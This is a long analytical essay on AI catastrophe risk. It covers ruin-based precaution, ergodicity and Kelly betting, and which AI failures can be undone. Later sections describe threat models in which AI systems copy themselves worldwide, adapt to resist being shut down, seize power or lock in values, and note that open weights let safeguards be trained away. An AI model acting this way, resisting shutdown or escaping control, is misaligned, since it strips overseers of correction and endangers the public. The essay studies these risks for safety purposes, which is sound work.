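Taleb and colleagues base their precautionary principle on the mathematics of ruin. Under this principle, anyone who proposes an action that could cause harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in ruin must show with near-certainty that the action is safe. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because they expect the damage from an accident to stay local. For local harm, they weigh the possible harm against the benefits.

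Taleb and colleagues measure harm as destruction added up over all the time it lasts, so they count the harm from ruin, which lasts forever, as infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They also argue that repeated small risks of ruin add up until ruin is practically certain, and that people can't wait for evidence because it would come too late. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

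Treating the cost of ruin as infinite is the weakest step in the argument. If harm that lasts forever is infinite, then so is a benefit that lasts forever, such as the eradication of a disease, but Taleb and colleagues simply assume that gains are finite. Infinite costs also make it impossible to rank bad options. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin and a one-in-two chance would be equally unacceptable, though anyone would choose the first. And if doing nothing also carries some risk of ruin, the principle rules out both acting and not acting.

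It seems better to treat ruin as enormously but not infinitely bad. If ruin is a million times as bad as a project is good, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin is far too high, but a one-in-a-billion chance might be acceptable. The economist Charles Jones applies this approach to AI and finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people value getting richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, very fast growth can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption drops off more steeply (γ, which measures the steepness, is 2 or more), his models justify only much smaller risks. One can therefore argue for great caution without treating ruin as infinitely bad, but one then has to defend the numbers used.

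The claim about repetition holds if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level and the exposures never stop. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the figure Taleb and colleagues use, the cumulative chance reaches one half after about 6,900 years of yearly exposures or 19 years of daily ones. But the claim fails if the hazard falls quickly enough, as in the 78 percent case, or if people stop in time.

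Taleb and colleagues could reply that people rarely stop, because each new risk looks as reasonable as the last. That is a good objection to a rule such as "accept any risk below one in ten thousand", which sets no limit on the total. A rule that limited the total risk over all time to 1 percent would avoid this objection if people could estimate the risks and would stop when they reached that limit. Both conditions are doubtful for AI, because nobody can measure the hazard of a training run to within a factor of ten, and competition gives companies a reason not to stop.

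Even a firm decision to stop developing a technology may not end the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risks of developing a new technology, which end when development does, from the risks of living with one that already exists. Nuclear weapons, for example, pose a risk every year whether or not anyone improves them. A civilization that stopped advancing at a dangerous level of technology would face a constant hazard, and ruin would eventually be certain. In a 2025 version of their paper, they therefore argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero. Training a much more powerful AI system looks like a development risk, so stopping should help, but it would do less about AI models that criminals can already download.

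The most common objection to the precautionary principle is that it would paralyze everyone, since nothing is totally safe. Taleb and colleagues reply that people look before they cross a road, and that a pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. They add that some risks are "practically of probability zero". Life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations a day for three billion years, so one more is very unlikely to end it.

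This reply is sensible, but it doesn't fit with treating ruin as an infinite harm. Infinity multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinity, so a risk that is practically zero should count as much as any other. Yet Taleb and colleagues do compare the sizes of risks, and say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not very worrying. Once they allow that, the dispute is about how small a risk has to be and how anyone could know that it is that small. For advanced AI, there is no three-billion-year record to use as evidence.

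They accept trial and error as long as each mistake stays within bounds, and they credit it with most of human progress because "local failure serves as information for improvement". They recommend barriers that stop harm from spreading, and they distrust attempts to prevent ruin by adding new interventions, which may bring their own risks. To follow this advice, a developer has to know beforehand that the next failure will stay local. That is probably true of an AI system that breaks down inside a sealed test environment, but probably not of one that has copied itself to computers around the world.

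## What do non-ergodicity and the Kelly criterion say about bets that can end the game?

The survival chances calculated so far don't include what the survivors gain. People accept some risk from AI because they hope for benefits such as faster science or better medicine. But a bet can pay well on average and still ruin nearly everyone who keeps taking it. The physicist Ole Peters illustrates this with a coin toss.

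### The average player and the typical player

A player starts with $100 and keeps tossing a fair coin. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50 percent, and tails cuts it by 40 percent. On average, a toss multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting amount, a loss of 10 percent over two tosses, or about 5 percent per toss. Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, point out that the longer the game lasts, the more certain any single player is to lose money at about this rate.

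After 100 tosses, the average across a very large number of players is more than $13,000, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. About 14 percent of players are ahead after 100 tosses, and only about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000. The average keeps rising because the largest possible gain grows so fast that it outweighs all the more likely losses, as the economist Roger Farmer explains in *The Peters Paradox*.

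A process is non-ergodic when the average along one path over time differs from the average across many parallel paths. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one person who rolls it a million times gets the same average as a million people who each roll it once. Peters's coin is non-ergodic because each toss multiplies the money left by earlier tosses. Many players could each gain close to 5 percent per toss by pooling their money after every toss and sharing it equally, which a lone player cannot do. Insurance helps with such losses in roughly the same way.

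Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give an example with an absorbing state, meaning one that can't be left. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each step it takes. The safe route takes 20 steps, so it earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, more than the safe route, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

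The figure of 89 points is misleading because it assumes that the robot is still there to start each trip. The chance that it completes trip *k* on the direct route is 0.99*ᵏ*. If a fatal trip earns nothing, a plan of *n* trips earns an average of

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The safe route earns 80*n* points over *n* trips. The direct route has the higher average only for plans of up to 22 trips. Its average never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the plan, and the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

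A player can limit the risk from the coin by staking only part of the money on each toss, but the robot can't put only part of itself at risk when it crosses the crowd. Even where staking less is possible, a learning system may not learn to do it. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train agents to choose their stakes on Peters's coin. The agents did better than if they had always staked everything, but they still ended with less than they started with.

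### The dispute over expected utility

Economists usually analyze risky choices with expected utility theory. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much the person values it. For each option, the person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last will turn down some bets that make money on average.

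In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, published in *Nature Physics* in 2019, Peters argued that expected utility theory tacitly assumes ergodicity. It averages over possible worlds, but a person lives in only one of them. Peters and Adamou summarized the complaint as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Peters proposed that people instead maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time.

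Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that only Peters's theory needs an assumption about ergodicity, and that expected utility theory makes none. Expected utility theory ranks options by their possible outcomes and probabilities, and it applies equally to a decision one person makes once. People who take an umbrella imagine rain that may never fall, but they don't need to believe in a parallel world where it does.

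They also describe a choice that the growth rule gets badly wrong. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies the money by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round that it multiplies the money by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which leaves practically nothing. The second process has a 99.97 percent chance of ending at $10 million, and almost anyone would choose it. The growth rule favors the first because it measures growth on a logarithmic scale. In powers of ten, the first process grows by −3 per round, while the second grows on average by about 1 − 200,000/10,000 = −19.

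The rule goes wrong because the game lasts only three rounds, which is not a long run. It would be a better guide over 100,000 rounds, because the disaster would almost surely have struck by then.

Peters replied in *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), and his 2026 paper with Adamou gives the current version of his argument. They show that the two theories agree if a person's utility matches the way their wealth changes. When gains and losses add up, the matching utility is linear, so a second dollar is worth as much as the first. When they multiply, it is logarithmic, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Peters and Adamou therefore expect people's caution to depend heavily on their circumstances, and report that recent experiments support this.

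Doctor and colleagues questioned an earlier experiment of this kind. The analysis treated each choice as though it paid out on its own, but participants made 312 choices under each set of rules, and the organizers then picked ten at random to decide the payment. People may also have been more cautious when gains multiplied simply because multiplication is harder to do mentally.

The dispute continued in 2023, when Ford and Kay argued in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that any general theory of such decisions must include psychology. Eleven researchers, including Peters, replied that the pair had made two mistakes. Ford and Kay maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism is still unanswered.

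Doctor and colleagues seem right about what expected utility theory assumes, and the theory can also handle repetition. A commenter on the forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* notes that two tosses of Peters's coin amount to a single gamble with a 25 percent chance of gaining 125 percent, a 50 percent chance of losing 10 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing 64 percent. One can combine any finite number of tosses this way and apply the usual theory to the result.

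For absorbing states, much of Peters's warning holds whichever side is right. Neither side disputes how often players of the coin game lose money or how soon the robot is likely to be destroyed. Ruin also means losing all later rounds, so people have to judge a whole course of action rather than each round in isolation. Ordinary averages are enough to show the robot's mistake if they cover its whole working life. Because a high average gain can go with almost no chance of survival, anyone who cites the average gain should also give the chance of survival.

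### How much to stake

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), the Bell Labs physicist John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should stake when he receives tips over an unreliable telephone line. The gambler can't gain without betting, but if he stakes everything on each tip, he will go broke at the first wrong one. The Kelly fraction is the share of his money to stake each time so that it grows fastest in the long run.

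Suppose the gambler stakes a share *f* of the money in every round. With probability *p* the bet wins and pays *b* for each dollar staked. With probability *q* = 1 − *p* it loses *a* of each dollar staked. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + *bf*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *af*. A gambler who starts with *W*₀ and wins *w* of *n* rounds ends up with

*Wₙ* = *W*₀ (1 + *bf*)ʷ (1 − *af*)ⁿ⁻ʷ

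Logarithms again turn the product into a sum. Over many rounds, the share of wins approaches *p*, so the growth per round, measured in logarithms, approaches

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + *q* ln(1 − *af*)

This curve rises to a single peak and then falls. At the peak its slope is zero, which means that

*pb*/(1 + *bf*) = *qa*/(1 − *af*)

Solving for *f*, and using the fact that *p* + *q* = 1, gives the Kelly fraction:

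*f* = *p*/*a* − *q*/*b*

If the answer is zero or less, the gambler shouldn't bet. Constantin stresses in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that the derivation doesn't assume people value money logarithmically. The logarithm appears because the results of successive bets multiply.

For Peters's coin, *p* and *q* are one half, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5. The Kelly fraction is 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.25, so the player should stake a quarter of their wealth on each toss. Heads then raises that wealth by 12.5 percent and tails cuts it by 10 percent.

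| Share staked on each toss | Average gain per toss | Typical growth per toss | Typical wealth after 100 tosses, from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | $186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | $100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, but typical growth peaks when players stake 25 percent of their wealth, falls to zero at 50 percent and is negative beyond that. A lone player who would typically lose money by staking more than half can therefore typically make money by staking less than half.

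Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, once used a simpler bet to explain the rule. The bettor has a 75 percent chance of winning and either gains the amount staked or loses it. Here *a* and *b* are both 1, so the Kelly fraction is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Someone with $100,000 should stake $50,000, and their money would typically grow by about 14 percent per round. Staking everything doubles the average gain, from 25 to 50 percent per round, but leaves only a 5.6 percent chance of having any money after ten rounds. If the chance of winning each round is 60 percent, the chance of having any money left falls to about half a percent, according to the post *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*.

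Bankman-Fried wanted to stake more than the Kelly fraction. He planned to give his money away, and he thought a second billion dollars would do nearly as much good as the first. Constantin agrees that someone who values money this way should accept even a double-or-nothing bet at fair odds, but doubts charity works like that. Donors fund the best projects first, so later money tends to do less good.

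In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson raised the more general objection that not everyone wants the fastest growth. In a long enough game, a Kelly bettor will almost surely end up with more money than someone who always stakes a different share of their wealth. But the chance of finishing ahead doesn't reflect how much more the bettor will have, so people who care about the size of their gains and losses can reasonably choose another stake.

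For someone whose utility is −1 divided by their wealth, losing half their money would be as bad as unlimited riches would be good. On the 75 percent bet, they should stake about 27 percent of their wealth, a little over half the Kelly fraction. The best stake is the same whether ten rounds remain or ten thousand, so a long game gives them no reason to bet the full Kelly fraction.

Samuelson also showed that choosing whatever is most likely to come out ahead can lead in circles. For example, suppose one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9, a second pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7, with each lottery's prizes equally likely. The first beats the second five times out of nine, the second beats the third just as often, and the third beats the first just as often. This is awkward for Peters and Adamou, whose basic criterion is to choose the process that is almost certain to be ahead after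 a long enough time.

### Betting civilization

If a loss takes the whole stake, *a* equals 1 and the Kelly fraction is *p* − *q*/*b*. That fraction is less than 1 unless the gambler is certain to win, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet that could lose it all.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this rule to technology in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (March 2023). The essay responds to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared fears about AI with earlier fears about nuclear power. Alexander agrees that people were too cautious about nuclear power. Building it faster might have caused one or two more Chernobyls, but it would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil fuel pollution. Alexander considers technology in general a great bet, but even a great bet doesn't justify staking everything, and in Alexander's view people do that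 when they pursue a technology that could destroy the world. Ten such bets at 50-50 odds would give humanity a 1 in 1,024 chance of living in unimaginable abundance and would otherwise kill everyone.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One was that AI research consists of many projects, such as the chess program Stockfish and the image generator Stable Diffusion, rather than a single bet. On this view, a Kelly bettor would try a few projects and put more into the next ones if those went well.

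That is good advice when failure ends only the project. But dividing a bet doesn't make it safer if any of the parts can lose everything. Ten steps that each carry a 6.7 percent chance of extinction are as dangerous as a single 50 percent gamble, unless the early steps provide warnings and people heed them. Past winnings aren't a buffer against extinction either, though a richer civilization may be able to afford better defenses.

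Other readers disputed the odds. One thought AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, a 5 percent chance of bringing great abundance and a 90 percent chance of doing neither. If every technology carried a 1 percent risk, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten of them. Some readers also saw a tension between treating AI as uniquely dangerous and imagining ten technologies like it. Both points are fair, and the figure of 1 in 1,024 is best read as an illustration of how fast repeated bets reduce the chance of survival. Still, even one bet with a 50 percent chance of extinction would be alarming.

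Uncertainty about the odds is a reason to stake less. Suppose a gambler believes that an even-money bet wins 75 percent of the time, when it actually wins 60 percent. Under the Kelly criterion, they stake half their money each round and typically lose about 3 percent per round, even though the bet favors them. A gambler who makes the opposite mistake, believing 60 percent when the truth is 75, stakes only 20 percent and still typically gains about 8 percent per round. In this example, overconfidence makes the gambler's money shrink, while excessive caution only slows its growth.

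Readers also objected that refusing the bet isn't safe. Nuclear war or a pandemic could destroy civilization while people wait, and AI might help prevent such a disaster. Suppose these dangers add up to a 0.1 percent chance of ruin per year. Civilization then has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If building advanced AI carried a one-time 5 percent risk of ruin but then halved the yearly danger for good, that chance would rise to 58 percent.

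On those numbers, humanity should build advanced AI at some point, but not necessarily soon. Waiting ten years would raise the risk from other dangers over that decade from about 0.5 percent to about 1 percent. If safety research during those years cut the risk from AI from 5 percent to 3 percent, the wait would be worthwhile. The calculation is different for a single company or country, because a developer who stops may only leave somebody else to take the same risk, whereas a gambler can avoid a bet by declining it.

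### How bad is ruin?

The Kelly rule has a deeper problem with extinction because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse any chance of losing everything, even one in a trillion, whatever the prize, and nobody lives like this. The rule also can't rank choices that all carry some risk of ruin, which is the same problem Taleb and colleagues have with infinite harm. The Kelly rule therefore can't settle how much risk of extinction is acceptable, so Alexander's argument also needs a view about how bad extinction would be.

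Someone at the other extreme values the future linearly, so a world with twice as much good in it is twice as valuable and an empty world is worth zero. Suppose this person has a button with a 99 percent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 1 percent chance of ending it. Each press multiplies the average value by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so they keep pressing. After 100 presses, the chance that the world still exists is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it does exist, it is about 10³⁰ times as valuable as before.

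The linear valuer would accept all 100 presses even if they had to commit to them in advance. They would also accept a 49 percent chance of ruin each time, although the world would then almost certainly end within a few presses. One commenter on the post about longtermism concludes, "If you are truly risk neutral, ruin games are good." Constantin thinks the question is whether people want vanishingly unlikely outcomes to dominate their decisions. Most people don't, but that is a judgment about values, and the linear valuer's arithmetic is correct.

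But they depend on an endless supply of doublings. If the best possible world were only about 1,000 times as valuable as today's, the linear valuer would stop after ten presses, when the chance of survival was still 90 percent.

Between these extremes are people who count ruin as a finite loss but value each improvement less than the last. Let the value of the world be 1 today and 0 after ruin, and suppose that winning a bet would add *g*. A bet with a chance *r* of ruin is worth taking if (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) is more than 1, which means that *r* must be less than

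*g*/(1 + *g*)

For someone who values happiness linearly, a doubling adds 1 to a starting value of 1, so the highest acceptable risk of ruin is 50 percent. The same commenter suggests valuing the world by the square root of the happiness in it. A doubling then adds only 0.41, and a button with a 51 percent chance of doubling happiness and a 49 percent chance of ending it is no longer worth pressing, since 0.51 × √2 is about 0.72, which is less than 1. But the highest acceptable risk is still 29 percent, which is not cautious. It also stays at 29 percent after every doubling, because each one multiplies the square root by the same amount. Someone who kept accepting a 25 percent risk would have a 5.6 percent chance of surviving ten rounds.

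The limit is about 9 percent if doubling the world's wealth would make the world only a tenth better, and about 0.1 percent if it would make the world a thousandth better. Jones found the same sensitivity to the value of getting richer in economic models of AI.

The limit also applies to a whole series of bets. Suppose the best future anyone could win is worth *M* times what people would have if they declined to bet. A plan that reaches it with probability *S* is worth at most *SM*, so it beats declining only if *S* is greater than 1/*M*. Someone who thinks the best future would be 20 percent better will never accept a plan with less than an 83 percent chance of survival, but might accept a one in a million chance if they thought it would be a million times better.

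Two people can therefore agree on the probability of every outcome of building a dangerous technology and still disagree about whether to build it, because they expect different futures without it. Someone who expects civilization to have a long and good future anyway has less to gain from the bet and more to lose than someone who expects it to collapse soon unless the bet succeeds.

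## Which AI failures can be undone, and which cannot?

To calculate the risk of ruin, people must be able to tell a permanent loss from a recoverable one. This isn't always easy with AI failures, and the size of the damage is a poor guide. A leaked file may hurt nobody on the day it leaks and still be impossible to get back. A more useful test is whether people can notice, stop and repair the failure while they can still act and before it spreads too far.

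### The time condition

Correction also has to be fast enough. A failure that leads toward ruin is recoverable only if

detection time + decision time + repair time < time to ruin

The time available to correct a failure starts running when the failure begins, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose a fault would lead to ruin after 30 days. If people take 20 days to notice it, 5 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, they finish 5 days too late, even though nobody was especially slow.

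People can sometimes gain time to repair a failure by containing it first. A crew that plugs a leak, for example, can wait until the ship reaches port to mend the hull. As long as the containment holds, people only have to notice the failure, decide what to do and contain it before the deadline.

Early warning is especially valuable when a failure spreads by copying itself. Suppose a faulty program starts on one machine, the number of affected machines doubles every day, and responders can clean at most 1,000. They have about ten days before it spreads to more machines than they can clean. Doubling the number they can clean would give them only one more day, the same as noticing the program a day sooner.

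Chin and colleagues describe how each stage can go wrong. Measurements may lag behind events, decision-makers may fail to act, and a sensible intervention may come at the wrong moment. Decisions can be slow even when the damage is obvious. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response.

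Gruetzemacher thinks that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and recommends automatic circuit breakers for such accidents, like the rules that halt trading on a falling stock market or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They reduce decision time to almost nothing. They also need to be easy to reset, because operators will soon disable a breaker that keeps stopping a hospital's computers for no good reason.

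### Faults that a developer can take back

The easiest failure to undo is a fault in a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can withdraw the model, return everyone to the previous version and work on a repair, much as OpenAI did with its long-running model in 2026. Withdrawal doesn't undo all the harm, though. If a faulty model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the developer can fix the model and society can recover, but the patient may already be dead.

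A flawed model is harder to repair once other companies have built it into their products or used its output to train new models. Kasirzadeh points out that a bug in one model could trigger failures in the systems that depend on it, and that corrupted data could spread through shared training pipelines. The developer might fix the original model in a day without knowing where all the copies of the flaw are. A shared flaw can also make many products fail at once, leaving customers without a sound alternative.

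Later models inherit some deliberate choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave lasting traces in later models, such as which training data to use or which instructions take priority. Jedlička compares them to railway gauges. An act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over gauges in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

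The American case is mildly encouraging because it shows that people can replace a whole network of early choices if they are willing to pay for it. Developers could likewise retrain a flawed model from scratch on clean data, but they would first have to know about the flaw, and tests might not reveal it.

### What nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot delete other people's copies. Safeguards in the model offer little protection because anyone with the weights can train them away. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*,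 Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments do more to protect weights, but this helps only if they act before the weights are stolen.

The release of a model's weights is permanent, but its consequences may not be. How long they last depends on what the model can do and how well people can defend against it. If criminals use a stolen model to find holes in software, defenders can use newer models to find and fix the same holes, so the stolen model gradually becomes less useful. Help with biological weapons may stay dangerous for much longer, because it is harder to protect human bodies than to fix software.

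Dangerous knowledge is harder still to contain, since people can remember it and pass it on without a computer. Once it is public, governments can only restrict the other things people need to use it. Nielsen writes that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed there was such a simple way to make a bomb that he refused to describe it. His remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. For engineered viruses, governments can control the equipment that makes genetic material and require suppliers to screen orders.

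Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", meaning a technology that could end humanity and is cheap and easy to make. Restricting materials wouldn't work, because the ingredients would be everywhere. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, but if it does, an AI that greatly speeds up science might find it. The safest correction is to stop before the discovery. For example, scientists who had been working toward mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, publicly abandoned the work after realizing that immune systems might not recognize such organisms.

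### Systems that are hard to switch off

When an AI system runs outside its developer's control, the chances of recovery depend partly on whether it resists. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee and use up a vital resource, such as energy or the cash that keeps financial markets working. People can stop that kind of accident by cutting the connections between the systems. A system trying to stay out of control will adapt to people's responses, so they may have to escalate from isolating particular machines to cutting off networks and finally shutting down the power supply.

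The last of these steps could itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher notes that a widespread loss of power could disrupt life support for billions of people. Whether people can stop such a system therefore depends on how much disruption they can withstand, so Gruetzemacher counts secure supplies of food and medicine as protection against AI. Leaders who know their country can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

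Even when no system has gone rogue, dependence on AI can make withdrawing it just as harmful. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that an attempt to eliminate electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, although engineers know how to turn it off. We could come to depend on AI in the same way. A hospital that has just started using AI for prescriptions can go back to its old methods within a week, but fifteen years later the staff who knew those methods have retired, and switching off the AI would kill patients.

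Dependence on a system is dangerous when the system goes wrong and people have no substitute. A hospital that relies on AI could keep a substitute available by training some staff in the old methods or by using a second system from a different developer. Either option costs money every year, and the spending will look wasteful as long as the AI works well.

### Seizure of power, and extinction

If an AI system seizes power, or a group of people does so with the help of obedient AI, the new rulers may be able to stop everyone else from undoing it, even if people know what went wrong and how to fix it.

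Human dictatorships have always ended eventually. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists four reasons governments have fallen or changed: foreigners intervene, leaders age and die, new technologies favor new values, and subjects or soldiers rebel. AGI could weaken each of these. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI rulers would not age, and machines that reliably obeyed orders would not mutiny. A government with a large enough economic and military lead could also keep any new technology from helping its opponents.

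The essay mentions an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than old age, so immortality alone wouldn't make their rule permanent.

Human extinction is the clearest example of a failure that cannot be undone, since nobody would be left to correct it. It might not permanently end civilization on Earth, however. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually develop a civilization.

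### How the ability to reverse can decline

Ruin can be accumulative, with smaller disruptions making a later collapse more likely. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents countries from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

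A more resilient society might have survived the same attack. Kasirzadeh depicts the accumulative route as a zigzag in which society makes local recoveries but becomes more fragile overall. The danger of collapse can therefore grow even during a long run of successful repairs.

The three-state model of working, damaged and ruined shows how misleading such a record can be. Suppose again that each damaged round has an 80 percent chance of repair and a 5 percent chance of ruin. About 6 percent of damage episodes then end in ruin. Now suppose each episode reduces people's ability to respond, so that the chance of repair per round falls by a tenth from one episode to the next. After ten episodes that all ended in repair, the chance that the next one ends in ruin is about 15 percent, more than double the original risk. Someone who counted only the ten repairs would have grown more confident over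 the same period.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why this ability might decline. People steer the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but the paper argues that more of their influence comes from being needed. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, so businesses have to attend to what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

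If AI does most of this work, people lose that influence even if every AI system follows instructions. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A company or tax office that replaces one department with AI can hire people again, but each replacement leaves people with a little less power to demand that the others be reversed. Companies and countries that refuse to automate may also fall behind their rivals.

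Fixing one problem can create a weakness elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government gives everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If the government later cut the payments, citizens would have less power to resist than they had as workers.

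Disempowerment by AI can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities such as food and land, because AI systems outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this economic route from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It suggests that much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met. These harms can occur even when every model works as intended, so withdrawing a faulty model wouldn't help.

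Noticing is probably the hardest part of the time condition, because the economy might be booming and public services improving while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws have become. They don't know at what point the loss becomes irreversible, and Kasirzadeh likewise leaves open how to find early warning signs. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

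### How a temporary arrangement could become permanent

Lock-in could also happen in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to hold power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come long before anyone had the means to hold power forever.

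The mathematics is the same as for survival, but here it applies to a regime that everyone else may want to fall. Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the chance. The regime then has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the chance instead stays at 10 percent in each of these lengthening periods, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it still has a 35 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years, which is hardly different from forever for the people living under it.

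Such a regime would also have to keep its values from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that computers could store them almost perfectly. If five copies of the same data each have an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that most are corrupted is about one in 100,000. An AI may still stop acting on the stored values, because it also has to learn and may change its mind as it does. To prevent this, the regime could keep a copy of the original AI, start it afresh for important decisions, and use it to check newer systems. The regime would then be using iterative correction to undo any departure from its original values.

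This argument shows at most that lock-in is possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that values can be kept from changing than that they can be stored, and they assume that someone has learned how to align AGI. If nobody has, people can't use AGI to lock in their own values, but they may lose power to it.

Some lasting arrangements would help people correct mistakes. For example, they might want to entrench free elections so that no later government could abolish them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways it approves of, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. Future people could then fix mistakes, if the founders chose the exceptions well.

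### Reasons to expect recovery

Humanity has survived every disaster so far, including the collapse of whole civilizations, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become a global one, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic spread around the world within months, but governments, hospitals and laboratories kept working well enough to respond. The connections that spread the virus also let scientists share what they had learned.

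Institutions also adapt. Nielsen, who is worried about advanced AI, grants that for every asbestos or leaded gasoline there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. For example, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. But Nielsen questions whether institutions can adapt quickly enough, since experts can misjudge a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy, an adviser to President Truman, assured him "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

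Jedlička mainly objects that the slow scenarios include the feedback that worsens a decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

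This is a fair criticism, and differences between countries would leave more places where a recovery could start. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might change that. Their case therefore depends heavily on AI replacing nearly all human work. If people remain necessary in even a few important jobs, they keep some bargaining power. Resistance could also be dangerous, and Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has yet built.

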